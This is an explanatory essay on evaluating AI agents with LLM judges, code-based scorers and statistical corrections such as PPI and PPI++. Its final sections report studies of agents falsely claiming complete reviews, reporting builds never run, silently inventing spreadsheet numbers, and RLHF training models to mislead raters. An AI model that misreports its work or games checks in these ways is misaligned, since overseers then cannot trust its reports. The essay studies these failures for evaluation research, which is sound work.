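Suppose a judge has rated 300 summaries from 1 to 5, and the team can afford expert ratings for 25. Several other models first rate all 300, which is cheap. The team calculates the average correlation *r* between the judge's ratings and those of the other models. It then draws 20 random sets of 25 summaries, calculates the same correlation *r*ₛ within each set, and keeps the set with the smallest difference

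|*r*ₛ − *r*|

Experts rate only that set. The method assumes that if the set represents the judge's agreement with other models, it will also represent the judge's agreement with people.

Across 15 sets of human ratings and five judges, this reduced the average error in the estimated correlation by 18.7% compared with random selection, so teams needed about a third fewer labels for the same accuracy. In the most favourable example, on medical text, 25 labels were as accurate as 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour for a specialist, the 25 labels avoided would have cost $1,041.67.

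The advantage is less dependable than those averages suggest. Metric Match beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when Unell and colleagues averaged the error over 40 repetitions, but in only 54% of single trials. A team picks its sample once, so the lower figure is closer to what it can expect. With 50 labels, the two methods were about even. The data were short texts rated on scales, not agents' work. The method also estimates correlations, and a rank correlation would not reveal a judge that ranks outputs in the right order but passes far too many of them. Metric Match therefore seems best suited to early development, when a team wants to discard bad judges quickly. A random sample is safer for the final test, partly because statistical corrections of the judge's scores usually require one.

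### How closely judges match people

*MKA* reports one of the highest agreement figures for agents' work. Its judge is an agent running on GPT-6 Luna that can render a deliverable's pages and inspect spreadsheet formulas. For the validation study, three experts in the field graded one deliverable from each of 50 tasks without knowing which model had made it. The experts saw the task's input files but the judge didn't, so the study also tested whether the rubric alone contained enough information for grading.

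The judge agreed with individual experts on 96.2% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.91. The experts agreed with one another on 99.8%, compared with 70.8% for GDPval's human graders. They agreed so closely because the criteria are factual checks, such as a computed value with a tolerance or a required field. Experts used their professional judgement to write the rubric, which took part of the three to eight hours an expert spent on each task.

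The team describes its judge as matching 96.4% of the agreement among humans. The judge disagreed with experts on 3.8% of criteria, 19 times the rate at which the experts disagreed with one another (0.2%). GPT-4 reached parity with people in 2023 at a much lower agreement rate, because people often disagreed about which chatbot's answer was better. Parity is therefore much easier to reach on vague questions than on factual ones, and a judge's absolute error rate is usually the more useful measure.

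MKA's judge passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts' majority had failed and failed 2.1% of those the majority had passed. Most false passes came from leniency, for instance when a deliverable mentioned the right value but committed to a different one. If these rates held for every model, a real gap of ten points between two models would appear as about nine, which rarely changes a ranking. The errors matter more if a deliverable must pass every criterion, a rule the team avoids for much the same reason as MBABench-2.0. The study also covered only the more heavily weighted criteria, so agreement on minor formatting points may differ. The team sees no sign that its OpenAI judge favours OpenAI's models, because GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models tested. This is weak evidence, since Astra might have scored lower with another judge.

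The judge for *iOSWorld* had the harder task of deciding, from screenshots and a list of actions, whether a phone agent had completed an errand. Four annotators labelled 128 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.6, and the judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, agreed with them 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. Only one person labelled each trajectory, so the study can't show how often two people would have agreed. It also can't show whether the judge's lowest kappa with any one annotator, 0.64, reflects the judge's mistakes or the annotator's.

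The team then scored the same trajectories with five other judges:

| Judge | Cohen's kappa with annotators | Share of trajectories passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

GPT-5.4, the larger version of the judge the team used, did worst. It wrongly passed one trajectory and wrongly failed 27, more than half of those the annotators had passed. A team that chose it for its size would have roughly halved its agent's measured score. The table also shows that matching pass rates is not enough, because Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini passed the same share of trajectories but not the same ones.

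The chosen judge's accuracy also varied with the kind of criterion. It made no errors on 27 criteria about taps and selections, but erred on 15% of those about whether the agent had reported the right answer. When people later labelled 32 trajectories from each of two other agents, kappa fell to 0.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash. Much of that drop could be chance, given so few trajectories, and the new labels came from single annotators without the calibration that preceded the first set. The drop is still a good reason to collect new labels whenever the agent changes. The Remote Labor Index provides a stronger reason, because its automated judge greatly overstated newer agents' success.

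### GDPval's tasks without its human graders

GDPval-AA automates grading that OpenAI gave to professionals. It keeps the 220 published tasks but compares models' submissions with one another, not with a professional's. For each match, Artificial Analysis picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5 as the judge. The judge receives the request, the reference files and the two submissions, randomly labelled A and B, and decides which submission is the better response. It gets documents as both text and page images, so it can see layout. Using judges from three companies limits the effect of any one judge's bias towards its own model family.

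The results are converted into Elo ratings, and the difference between two models' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. A ten-point lead means winning about 51% of matches, so these three are effectively tied.

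Researchers already use these ratings to guide training. *WorkFactory* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on artificial office tasks and estimated that its rating rose from 879 to 1565, enough to beat the version from before training in about 98% of matches. The study also compared amounts of training data, ways of building the tasks, and teacher models, whose work the small model learned to imitate. GDPval's human grading takes roughly 2,000 hours of professional time per model, which would have made this study too expensive.

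Some independent evidence supports ranking models this way. Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, found that rankings from pairwise comparisons agreed strongly with rankings by accuracy on questions with known answers. But professional work rarely has a known answer. The margins on the leaderboard would be just as narrow if all three judges shared a taste that professionals don't, and an agent trained to imitate a style the judges like could gain points without doing better work. Like any ranking, the leaderboard also doesn't show whether a client would accept the work.

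The MKA team's test on GDPval suggests that the choice of scorer can affect the conclusion. Graded against the experts' published rubrics, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.1% with its image viewer and 88.2% without it, and the team concludes that GDPval tasks hardly need vision. In OpenAI's study, however, GPT-5 won more often when prompted to inspect its pages. The two experiments used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the rubrics may give little credit for a tidy page.

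### Letting code decide

A stronger form of the view is that code should decide success wherever possible. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a study of agents that build their own tools, counts a task only if it has an expected output or a purpose-built check. It never gives credit "because the answer was long or plausible". Businesses also use conventional software to grade agents, according to The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents*.

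*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to professional work on a large scale, with 1,490 tasks across 55 fields, mostly taken from projects that experts had already completed. Sun, Han and colleagues think progress tends to speed up once a field has a widely used test with checkable results, and they want such tests for work like engineering and finance. In their view, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index depend on expensive human grading.

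Each task comes with a scorer, a program that rates the agent's files from 0 to 1 against reference files the agent can't see. Depending on the task, the scorer may compare numbers within a tolerance, measure the distance between two 3D surfaces, or replay the same user actions in two versions of a game. Most tasks also have a gate, a requirement the files must meet to score above zero. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if the tool would collide with something. If they pass the gate, the scorer measures how closely the finished surface matches the reference.

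Reviewers reject any task whose only proposed check is to ask a model whether the result looks correct, and engineers then redesign it. A minority of tasks, such as those that produce video, still need a model, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions about specific evidence, and code adds up the answers. Experts also validate the scorer before any agent runs, by checking that the reference is right and that the tolerances are neither too tight nor too loose.

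This let Sun and colleagues test about 30 combinations of model and agent software on roughly 150 public tasks. GDPval's graders took more than an hour per output. At that pace, people would have needed at least 4,500 hours to judge each output once. The best combination passed 24% of tasks in full, and none passed more than 2.6% of the hardest group.

Automated scoring narrows the range of work that can be evaluated. Sun and colleagues give "design an RPG game with monsters" as an example of an unsuitable task, because nothing objective defines success. Their suitable alternative is to reproduce an existing game, matching its maps, characters and events. That task is demanding, but it leaves out the invention that a client commissioning a new game would pay for. *Beyond Task Completion* similarly leaves a whole area of tool use out of its numerical claims.

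Scoring code can also be wrong. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, fixed three defects that stopped some tasks from returning any score. It also audited successful trajectories to check whether an agent had found the hidden test files. A check of the final result may miss damage done along the way, so AutomationBench-AA, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, uses code to check things the agent was supposed to leave alone and scores the task zero if any of them has changed. The company's data analysis benchmark uses both code and a judge. A numerical check can overturn a fail from the judge but not a pass, because a mismatch might only be a difference in format.

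### What the task has to allow

Both forms of automated scoring require someone to define success before seeing the output. The scorer also needs access to evidence that shows whether the output meets that definition. Some of the false fails in MKA occurred because the judge read the code of an interactive page without running it.

An LLM judge also has to be validated against human judgments, so people have to agree reasonably well about the outputs. The validation has to cover outputs like those the judge will score later, including ones from stronger agents. Scoring with code has stricter requirements. Every acceptable result must match a reference within some tolerance or satisfy rules that someone can program, and the agent must have no easy way to pass the check without doing the work.

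The law firm's ledger of client costs nearly meets all of these conditions, because the misplaced fees have a known total and the accounts either reconcile or don't. The golf club's reservations manual has to be "easy to follow", so code has almost nothing to compare. A judge could still score the manual, but a team could validate that judge only as far as concierges agree on which manuals are easy to follow.

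## The case for correcting automated scores with a small human sample

An automated judge that does well in validation still makes mistakes, and it may make more of them on another agent's work. Statisticians can correct for these mistakes without improving the judge, by measuring its average error on a small random set of outputs that people have also labelled and adjusting the estimate for it. This doesn't require trusting the judge, because a poor one makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

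The outputs with both human labels and judge scores form the calibration sample. The method estimates an average, such as the share of an agent's outputs that people would accept, but a person still has to look at a particular output to judge whether it is acceptable.

### Many judge scores or few human labels

Suppose an agent has processed 2,200 supplier invoices. Accountants check a random 200 of them, and a judge scores all 2,200. The judge passes 70% of the 2,000 that nobody checked. On the other 200, the verdicts are:

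| | Accountants pass | Accountants fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 108 | 36 | 144 |
| Judge fails | 12 | 44 | 56 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The judge and the accountants agree on 76% of the sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47, which makes the judge mediocre but still useful.

The accountants passed 120 of 200, or 60%. The standard error, which is the typical error from random sampling, is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 53% to 67%. The estimate is unbiased, but the interval is too wide to detect a modest improvement in the agent.

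The judge's 70% pass rate has a standard error of only one point, but it overstates how often the accountants would pass the outputs. In the sample of 200, the judge passed 36 outputs that the accountants failed and failed only 12 that they passed, a net excess of 24, or 12 points. Having the judge score two million invoices would shrink the standard error almost to zero but would not reduce this bias.

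Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, found the same thing in votes from Chatbot Arena. They tested two judges on three pairs of models. In three of the six combinations, 90% intervals built from raw judge verdicts contained the human win rate in 0% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

The bias depends on the agent, so it doesn't cancel out when agents are compared. With the invoice judge's error rates, an agent that deserves to pass 10% of the time would score 49.5%, and one that deserves to pass 90% of the time would score 85.5%, which shrinks the gap between them from 80 points to 36. If the judge's error rates also differ between agents, their ranking can change too.

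Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe an extreme case in which a judge answers yes-or-no questions and marks other models by whether they match its answers. If every model is right wherever the judge is right, and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, each of those extra correct answers loses a mark, so the best model comes last. In a more realistic test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B answered 79% of questions correctly but, when used as the judge, ranked the top ten models in badly wrong order.

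### Three corrections

The oldest correction dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen wanted to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. It needs two error rates. Sensitivity, *s*, is another name for recall: the judge passed 108 of the 120 outputs that the accountants passed, so *s* = 0.90. Specificity, *t*, is the share of bad outputs that the judge fails, here 44 of 80, or 0.55. If people would pass a share θ of all outputs, the judge's pass rate *p* combines correct passes and false ones:

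p = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + t − 1) ÷ (s + t − 1)

For the invoices, this is (0.70 + 0.55 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.55 − 1) = 0.25 ÷ 0.45, or about 56%.

The formula magnifies errors when its denominator, *s* + *t* − 1, is small. The denominator is zero for a judge that guesses. Here it is 0.45, which more than doubles any error in the numerator, and the specificity, *t*, is estimated from only 80 outputs. If the judge had marked four more of them as failures, *t* would be 0.60 and the corrected estimate would be 60%. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 6.6 points, nearly twice that of an estimate from the human labels alone.

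Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which dates from 2023, skips the error rates and measures the average gap between judge and human directly:

θ = judge's pass rate on the 2,000 − (judge's pass rate on the 200 − human pass rate on the 200)

This gives 70% − (72% − 60%) = 58%. Both sets are random draws from the same invoices, so the judge's expected pass rate is the same in each and cancels out, leaving only the human pass rate. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any judge, even one that passes or fails invoices at random.

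Unbiased doesn't mean precise. With *n* outputs that only the judge has scored and *m* that people have labelled too, the variance (the square of the standard error) is

p(1 − p) ÷ n + Var(D) ÷ m

where *D* is the judge's verdict minus the human's. *D* is +1 for 36 outputs, −1 for 12 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.24 − 0.12² = 0.2256. The accountants' own verdicts have a variance of 0.24, which is hardly larger. Adding the sampling noise in the 2,000 judge scores brings the standard error to about 3.5 points again. Strictly, it rises from 3.46 to 3.51. The team has paid for 2,000 judge scores and gained nothing.

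Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this with a tuned weight. The PPI sum rearranges to 60% + (70% − 72%). The judge passed two points more of the labelled sample than of the other invoices, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than average, and PPI takes off the full two points. That is too much for such a weak judge. The accountants passed 75% of the outputs that the judge passed and 21% of those it failed. An extra point on the judge's pass rate is therefore worth only about 0.54 points on the accountants'. PPI++ scales the adjustment by a weight λ:

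θ = 60% + λ(70% − 72%)

At λ = 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and at λ = 1 it is plain PPI. The weight that minimises the variance is

λ = [Cov(human, judge) ÷ Var(judge)] × n ÷ (n + m)

The part in brackets is the 0.54 just described, and the rest reduces it slightly because the 2,000 scores are themselves a sample. Here λ is about 0.49, the estimate is 59%, and the standard error is about 3.1 points. It would take about 256 human labels alone to match that standard error, so the judge's scores add as much precision as roughly 55 extra labels.

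| Estimate | Pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge scores alone | 70% | 1.0 points, plus a bias of about 12 |
| Human labels alone | 60% | 3.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 56% | 6.6 points |
| PPI | 58% | 3.5 points |
| PPI++ | 59% | 3.1 points |

By the same algebra, plain PPI beats human labels alone only if the part in brackets exceeds (1 + m ÷ n) ÷ 2. For the invoices, that threshold is 0.55, and this judge's value is slightly below it.

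### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues proved that the order in the table holds generally for pass-or-fail labels. In large samples, PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. PPI++ with the best weight reaches the lowest variance any standard estimator can achieve from the same data.

Rogan-Gladen does badly because it uses the labelled sample only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the most direct evidence in the sample, the 60% pass rate people gave. A maximum-likelihood estimate uses both the error rates and the 60%, and Chen and colleagues show that it matches PPI++ in large samples. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also uses a likelihood-based method, which lets the judge's error rates vary between groups of outputs.

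In simulations with 2,000 outputs, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both only 0.6, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

The Chatbot Arena data are less encouraging. Chen and colleagues gave each estimator human labels for a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 labels. Average 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. By the ordinary formula, the human labels alone would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points, so PPI++ beat the other corrections but gained nothing over ignoring the judge. The judges were close to guessing on some model pairs. Estimating the weight from so few labels probably also added noise, since the guarantee that tuning never hurts is a large-sample result.

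In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked when a judge with a Rogan-Gladen correction needs fewer human labels than direct checking. They had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Even with unlimited free judge scores and an ideal split of the labels, only six pairs saved any labels on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. These results are strong evidence against Rogan-Gladen as a way to save labels, but not against PPI++, which can reduce its weight on a poor judge to zero.

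Rogan-Gladen does have one advantage, which is that the labelled outputs can have a different mix of good and bad from the outputs being scored. The labelled good outputs still have to be representative of the good outputs being scored, and the labelled bad ones of the bad outputs. A team could therefore reuse labels from an older agent with a lower pass rate, provided the judge's error rates hadn't changed.

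### How correlation limits the saving

With the best weight, the variance of PPI++ simplifies to

θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − ρ²) ÷ m + ρ² ÷ N]

where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts and *N* is the number of outputs the judge has scored, including the labelled ones. More judge scores shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited scores, each human label is worth at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

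labels used alone. For the invoices, ρ² is 0.24 and the limit is 1.32, so the 200 labels can never do the work of more than about 264. They already do the work of 256. A correlation of 0.7 would roughly double the value of each label, and 0.9 would multiply it by five.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports an example of this limit from a shopping search test, which estimated the share of the top four results that people consider relevant. With 30 human labels alone, the estimate had a standard error of 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human labels alone would give. But 3,000 queries gave nearly the same standard error, so most of the $946 spent on judging did little to reduce it.

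Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator can beat this limit when scores are pass-or-fail and the labels are a random sample. They also proved that the squared correlation, ρ², is at most 0.5 when the judge's verdicts match the true ones no more often than the system succeeds. If the judge has to solve the task to mark it, this condition roughly means that the judge is no more accurate at the task than the system. Under this condition, no correction can make one label more informative than two labels used alone.

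Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks. A rule that passed every output unread would be right 95% of the time. A judge does better than that rule each time it fails a bad output and worse each time it fails a good one, so if it is right no more than 95% of the time, at least half of its fails must be wrong. At best, it fails all of the 5% of outputs that are bad and another 5% that are good. It then agrees with people 95% of the time, but ρ² is 0.47, so its verdicts explain less than half of the variation in human verdicts, and each human label is worth only 1.9 labels used without the judge.

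High agreement with human annotators doesn't guarantee that an automated judge reduces the number of human labels needed. If people pass 95% of an agent's outputs and the judge also passes 95%, but its verdicts are unrelated to quality, the judge agrees with people 90.5% of the time by chance and saves no labels.

In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, the chatbot questions used by Zheng and colleagues, the best possible saving in labels stayed below a factor of two, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but the limit still held when Llama 3.1 405B judged a stronger model.

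The theorem's limit also applies to agents that usually fail, if the judge is right no more often than a rule that fails everything. At least half of the judge's passes are then wrong. This was true of the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables when people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every deliverable that people accepted, ρ² could be no higher than 0.31, so each human verdict would count for at most about 1.4 verdicts used without the judge. Correction could have removed the judge's bias on that model but couldn't have replaced many of the human evaluators.

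The limit is much looser when checking an output is easier than producing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge makes ε times as many errors as the system has failures, each human label can be worth up to 2 ÷ ε labels used without the judge. An expert's answer key can make a judge that accurate. Benchek and colleagues' accounting judge worked from such a key, and its counts give a ρ² of about 0.89, so a label on one criterion could be worth nearly nine. Judges that already need little correction save the most labels, so the method helps least where a team would most like to avoid paying experts.

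### Using the judge to choose the sample

The judge's scores can also help before labeling begins, through stratified sampling. A team can sort the outputs into bands by score, randomly select outputs from each band for people to label, in proportion to the band's size, and then weight each band's human pass rate by that size.

In the invoice example, the judge gives only a pass or a fail, so there are two bands. The accountants would check 140 invoices that the judge passed and 60 that it failed. If they again passed 75% of the first group and 21% of the second, the estimate would be 0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 21%, or about 59%, with a standard error of about 3.0 points. This is as precise as PPI++ and doesn't require estimating a weight. Stratified sampling prevents the sample from containing too many outputs that the judge passed, an imbalance that PPI++ adjusts for afterwards.

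In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how much correction adds once a team has sampled this way. They used three sets of human preferences between chatbot answers, as well as AttributedQA, in which 19 systems answer the same 1,000 questions and people judge whether the cited evidence supports each answer. Because people had already labelled everything, the researchers could reveal only a quarter of the labels and compare each estimate with the full result.

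On the preference data, sorting into ten bands cut the squared error by 7% to 38% compared with unsorted sampling. Adding the best fixed correction cut the error by only another 1.00% to 5.27% across all the data. These figures are an upper limit for this kind of correction, because Liu and colleagues calculated the ideal weights from the complete human labels. When they estimated the weights from the revealed labels, as a real team would have to, the correction slightly increased the error in all eight preference comparisons. Without sorting, a similar correction cut the error by 5% to 38%. Sorting and correction mostly use the same information, so a team that has done one gains little from the other.

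A team can also take more labels from bands where human verdicts vary most, since a band in which people pass everything needs few labels. But it is hard to know which bands those are. Liu and colleagues used the judge's uncertainty as a guide, which lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems and halved it for one. For another system, it raised the error by 72%. The judge's uncertainty was very low for that system's highest-scoring answers, so the rule cut the number of labels in that band from 25 to five, but people had rejected 23% of those answers.

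Active sampling sets a separate probability of human labelling for each output, usually higher where the judge is unsure. To keep the estimate unbiased, an output with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times if chosen. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) derives the probabilities that make the best use of a fixed budget, either from past human labels or from a judge's predictions. In Liu and colleagues' tests on AttributedQA, one active method, RobustASI, beat its own version with uniform sampling for 18 of 19 systems. It beat proportional sampling from ten bands for only four of the 19, and it exceeded its label budget in about 48% of runs. A comparison with unsorted random sampling would have greatly overstated its advantage.

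Lower error for each system doesn't always produce a better ranking. With 100 labels per system, proportional sampling picked the wrong winner among the 19 systems 10.1% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the rule based on the judge's uncertainty. At 250 labels, the uncertainty rule had lower error for most systems but still chose the winner less reliably than proportional sampling. Ranking depends on the differences between estimates, especially among the leading systems, so a method can reduce error for most systems while making the top few harder to tell apart.

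Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from five to ten bands and a weighted average of the human labels, which is sensible for most teams. Fewer bands are better when the budget is small. On one dataset, spreading 100 labels over 40 bands left 30 bands with only two labels each. PPI++ remains useful when, as often happens, the human labels were collected first and it is too late to choose a better sample.

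### Dividing the budget

Human labels and judge scores both cost money, and Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a rule for dividing a budget between them. Write the variance as *A* ÷ *N* + *B* ÷ *m*, where *N* counts judge scores and *m* human labels, and let the costs per item be *c*ⱼ and *c*ₕ. At the best split, the last dollar reduces the variance equally whichever way the team spends it:

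A ÷ (N²cⱼ) = B ÷ (m²cₕ)

Rearranging gives the square-root rule:

m ÷ N = √(cⱼ ÷ cₕ) × √(B ÷ A)

If human labels become four times as expensive, the team should label half as large a share of the outputs. For PPI++, *B* ÷ *A* is (1 − ρ²) ÷ ρ², so the team needs more human labels when the judge is weaker.

When a budget is split optimally between human labels and automated scores, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. Comparing the two shares is therefore an easy way to check a split. In Landesberg and Narayan's example, a judge scored 1,000 outputs, each at about a sixteenth of the cost of a reference label, and 50 of the outputs also had reference labels. Those labels took about 44% of the spending but accounted for 90% of the variance. Under the rule, 17% of the outputs should be labelled instead of 5%.

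The split doesn't need to be exact. Suppose an accountant's label costs 100 times as much as a judge score. Under the rule, the accountants would then check about 18% of the invoices instead of 9%. The same budget would buy 210 labels and about 1,185 judge scores, and the standard error would fall only from 3.06 to 3.03 points. Spending the whole budget on human labels would give a standard error of 3.29 points.

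Whether to use the judge at all can matter more than how to split the budget between judge scores and human labels. At the invoice judge's correlation with human labels, the team does better to spend the whole budget on human labels unless a judge score costs less than about 7% as much as a human label. For invoices the agent has already processed, a score costs only the judge's fee. On a benchmark, each additional score also requires another run of the agent, which can cost far more than the judging.

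### Random samples and trusted labels

All of these estimates require the labelled outputs to be a random sample of the outputs being scored, or the team to know each output's chance of selection and weight it accordingly. If the accountants check only invoices that suppliers complained about, the judge's error on those may be very different from its error on the rest, and subtracting it could make the estimate worse. The team also can't estimate the judge's error from labels it used to tune the judge.

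The assumption can also fail when the agent changes. On the Remote Labor Index's four earlier systems, the judge's pass rate matched the human pass rate, so a correction learned from them would have left GPT-5.5's inflated score almost unchanged.

Landesberg and Narayan propose testing for this with a few new labels on each system. If the corrected scores are still off on average, the team recalibrates or declines to report a pass rate. In a test on coding problems, where unit tests supplied the true verdicts, the researchers calibrated GPT-4o-mini's scores on code written by GPT-4o. The calibration held for two other versions of GPT-4o with different instructions, but it overstated the pass rate of GPT-4o-mini's own code by 6.5 points, perhaps because the model was judging its own code. Reusing one calibration for several agents saves money, but a few dozen new labels per agent are an inexpensive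 way to check that it still holds.

The remaining assumption is that the human labels are correct. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared PPI with another correction on four sets of short texts. On average, both gave estimates closer to the reference results than those from a few expert labels alone, but the reference results were also built from expert labels. The corrected figure estimates what the annotators would have decided if they had checked everything. If they tend to approve invoices with a well-hidden error, the estimate will count those invoices as passes, and its confidence interval will not reflect those mistakes.

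## The case that human approval is becoming a weak test

Some researchers expect annotators' mistakes to become more serious as agents improve. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues predicted in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that even experienced experts would soon be unable to judge models' work reliably. In this view, people approve work that looks right, and appearance becomes a less reliable sign of correctness as agents take on longer and more specialised tasks.

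Suppose a reviewer approves all good outputs, 5% of those with an obvious fault, and 70% of those with a subtle one. Suppose also that a newer agent makes far fewer obvious faults than the old one but just as many subtle ones.

| Per 100 outputs | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious faults | 50 | 5 |
| Subtle faults | 10 | 10 |
| Bad outputs the reviewer passes | 9.5 | 7.25 |
| Share of bad outputs passed | 16% | 48% |
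| Share of approved work that is bad | 19% | 8% |

The reviewer is no worse than before but now passes nearly half of the bad outputs. Approved work has still improved because the agent has, though the review contributes less. It cuts the share of bad work from 60% to 19% for the older agent, but only from 15% to 8% for the newer one.

Reviewers may approve bad work because they lack time or skill, or because they see only the final response and not how the agent reached it. More time, better-qualified reviewers and a record of the agent's steps can help with these problems. But the developer may also have trained the agent on people's approval, which rewards convincing work whether or not it is correct, and these measures don't change what the agent learned from that training.

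### Too little time or skill

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI measured how many bugs competent people miss when they review code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and other contractors from the same pool reviewed it. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. They caught far fewer of the hidden bugs than ChatGPT did, even though the researchers had asked the contractors for bugs that a model missed at least once in three attempts.

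McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to the reviewers' short critiques, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. People find hidden bugs harder to spot than the errors models make on their own, so the study probably overstates how much reviewers miss in ordinary work.

Reviewers of agents' work may not realise that they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents whose code sometimes contained silent defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though the share of defects they found varied substantially. A team therefore can't rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which outputs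 need a second look.

### What the final response leaves out

A careful expert can still misjudge an agent's work if the final response misreports it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on twelve models to review sets of files, for example to look for security holes in a billing service. Every set was small enough for the models to read in full. Code then checked each trajectory and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent.

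In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It falsely claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of those 774 runs, didn't mention the gap in 27.5% and admitted it in 19.6%. The agent admitted no gap in at most 988 of all runs, and 622 of those were incomplete. A user who assumed a review was complete unless the agent admitted a gap would therefore have been wrong at least 63% of the time.

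Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews. Agents instructed to delegate work to other agents covered more files, but most of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

These rates probably don't apply to everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the five scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But other studies have found similar misreporting. In *AgentLens* (2026), 13 of 32 reviews of coding agents' trajectories noted overstated or unverifiable checks, such as an agent reporting a successful build without having run one. An agent described in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) couldn't read its source data, so it filled a spreadsheet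 with plausible invented numbers. It didn't mention this even in its recorded reasoning, so an annotator would have had to compare the numbers with the source to notice.

An agent can also give a correct final response after following a faulty process. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a test of automated judges for customer-support agents, includes an agent that issues a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible. The customer may well have been eligible, and the confirmation message would look the same either way. Only the trajectory shows that the agent skipped the check and might refund an ineligible customer next time.

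Trajectories often contain the evidence needed to catch an error. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. People have trouble using this evidence too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed list of its steps, with summaries in between, still missed small errors with large effects. Giving annotators the trajectory makes it possible to find these errors, but also gives them much more to read, which worsens any shortage of time.

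### Models trained on approval

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model called a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model so that its outputs earn higher predicted ratings. If raters sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, training can teach the model to produce more of them.

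*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on people. In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a story and argued for it. In the other, a model wrote a short program. For the stories, the researchers trained a model against two reward models, one based on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on ratings of similar arguments. For programming, they had found that people usually tested a program with two or three simple cases, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

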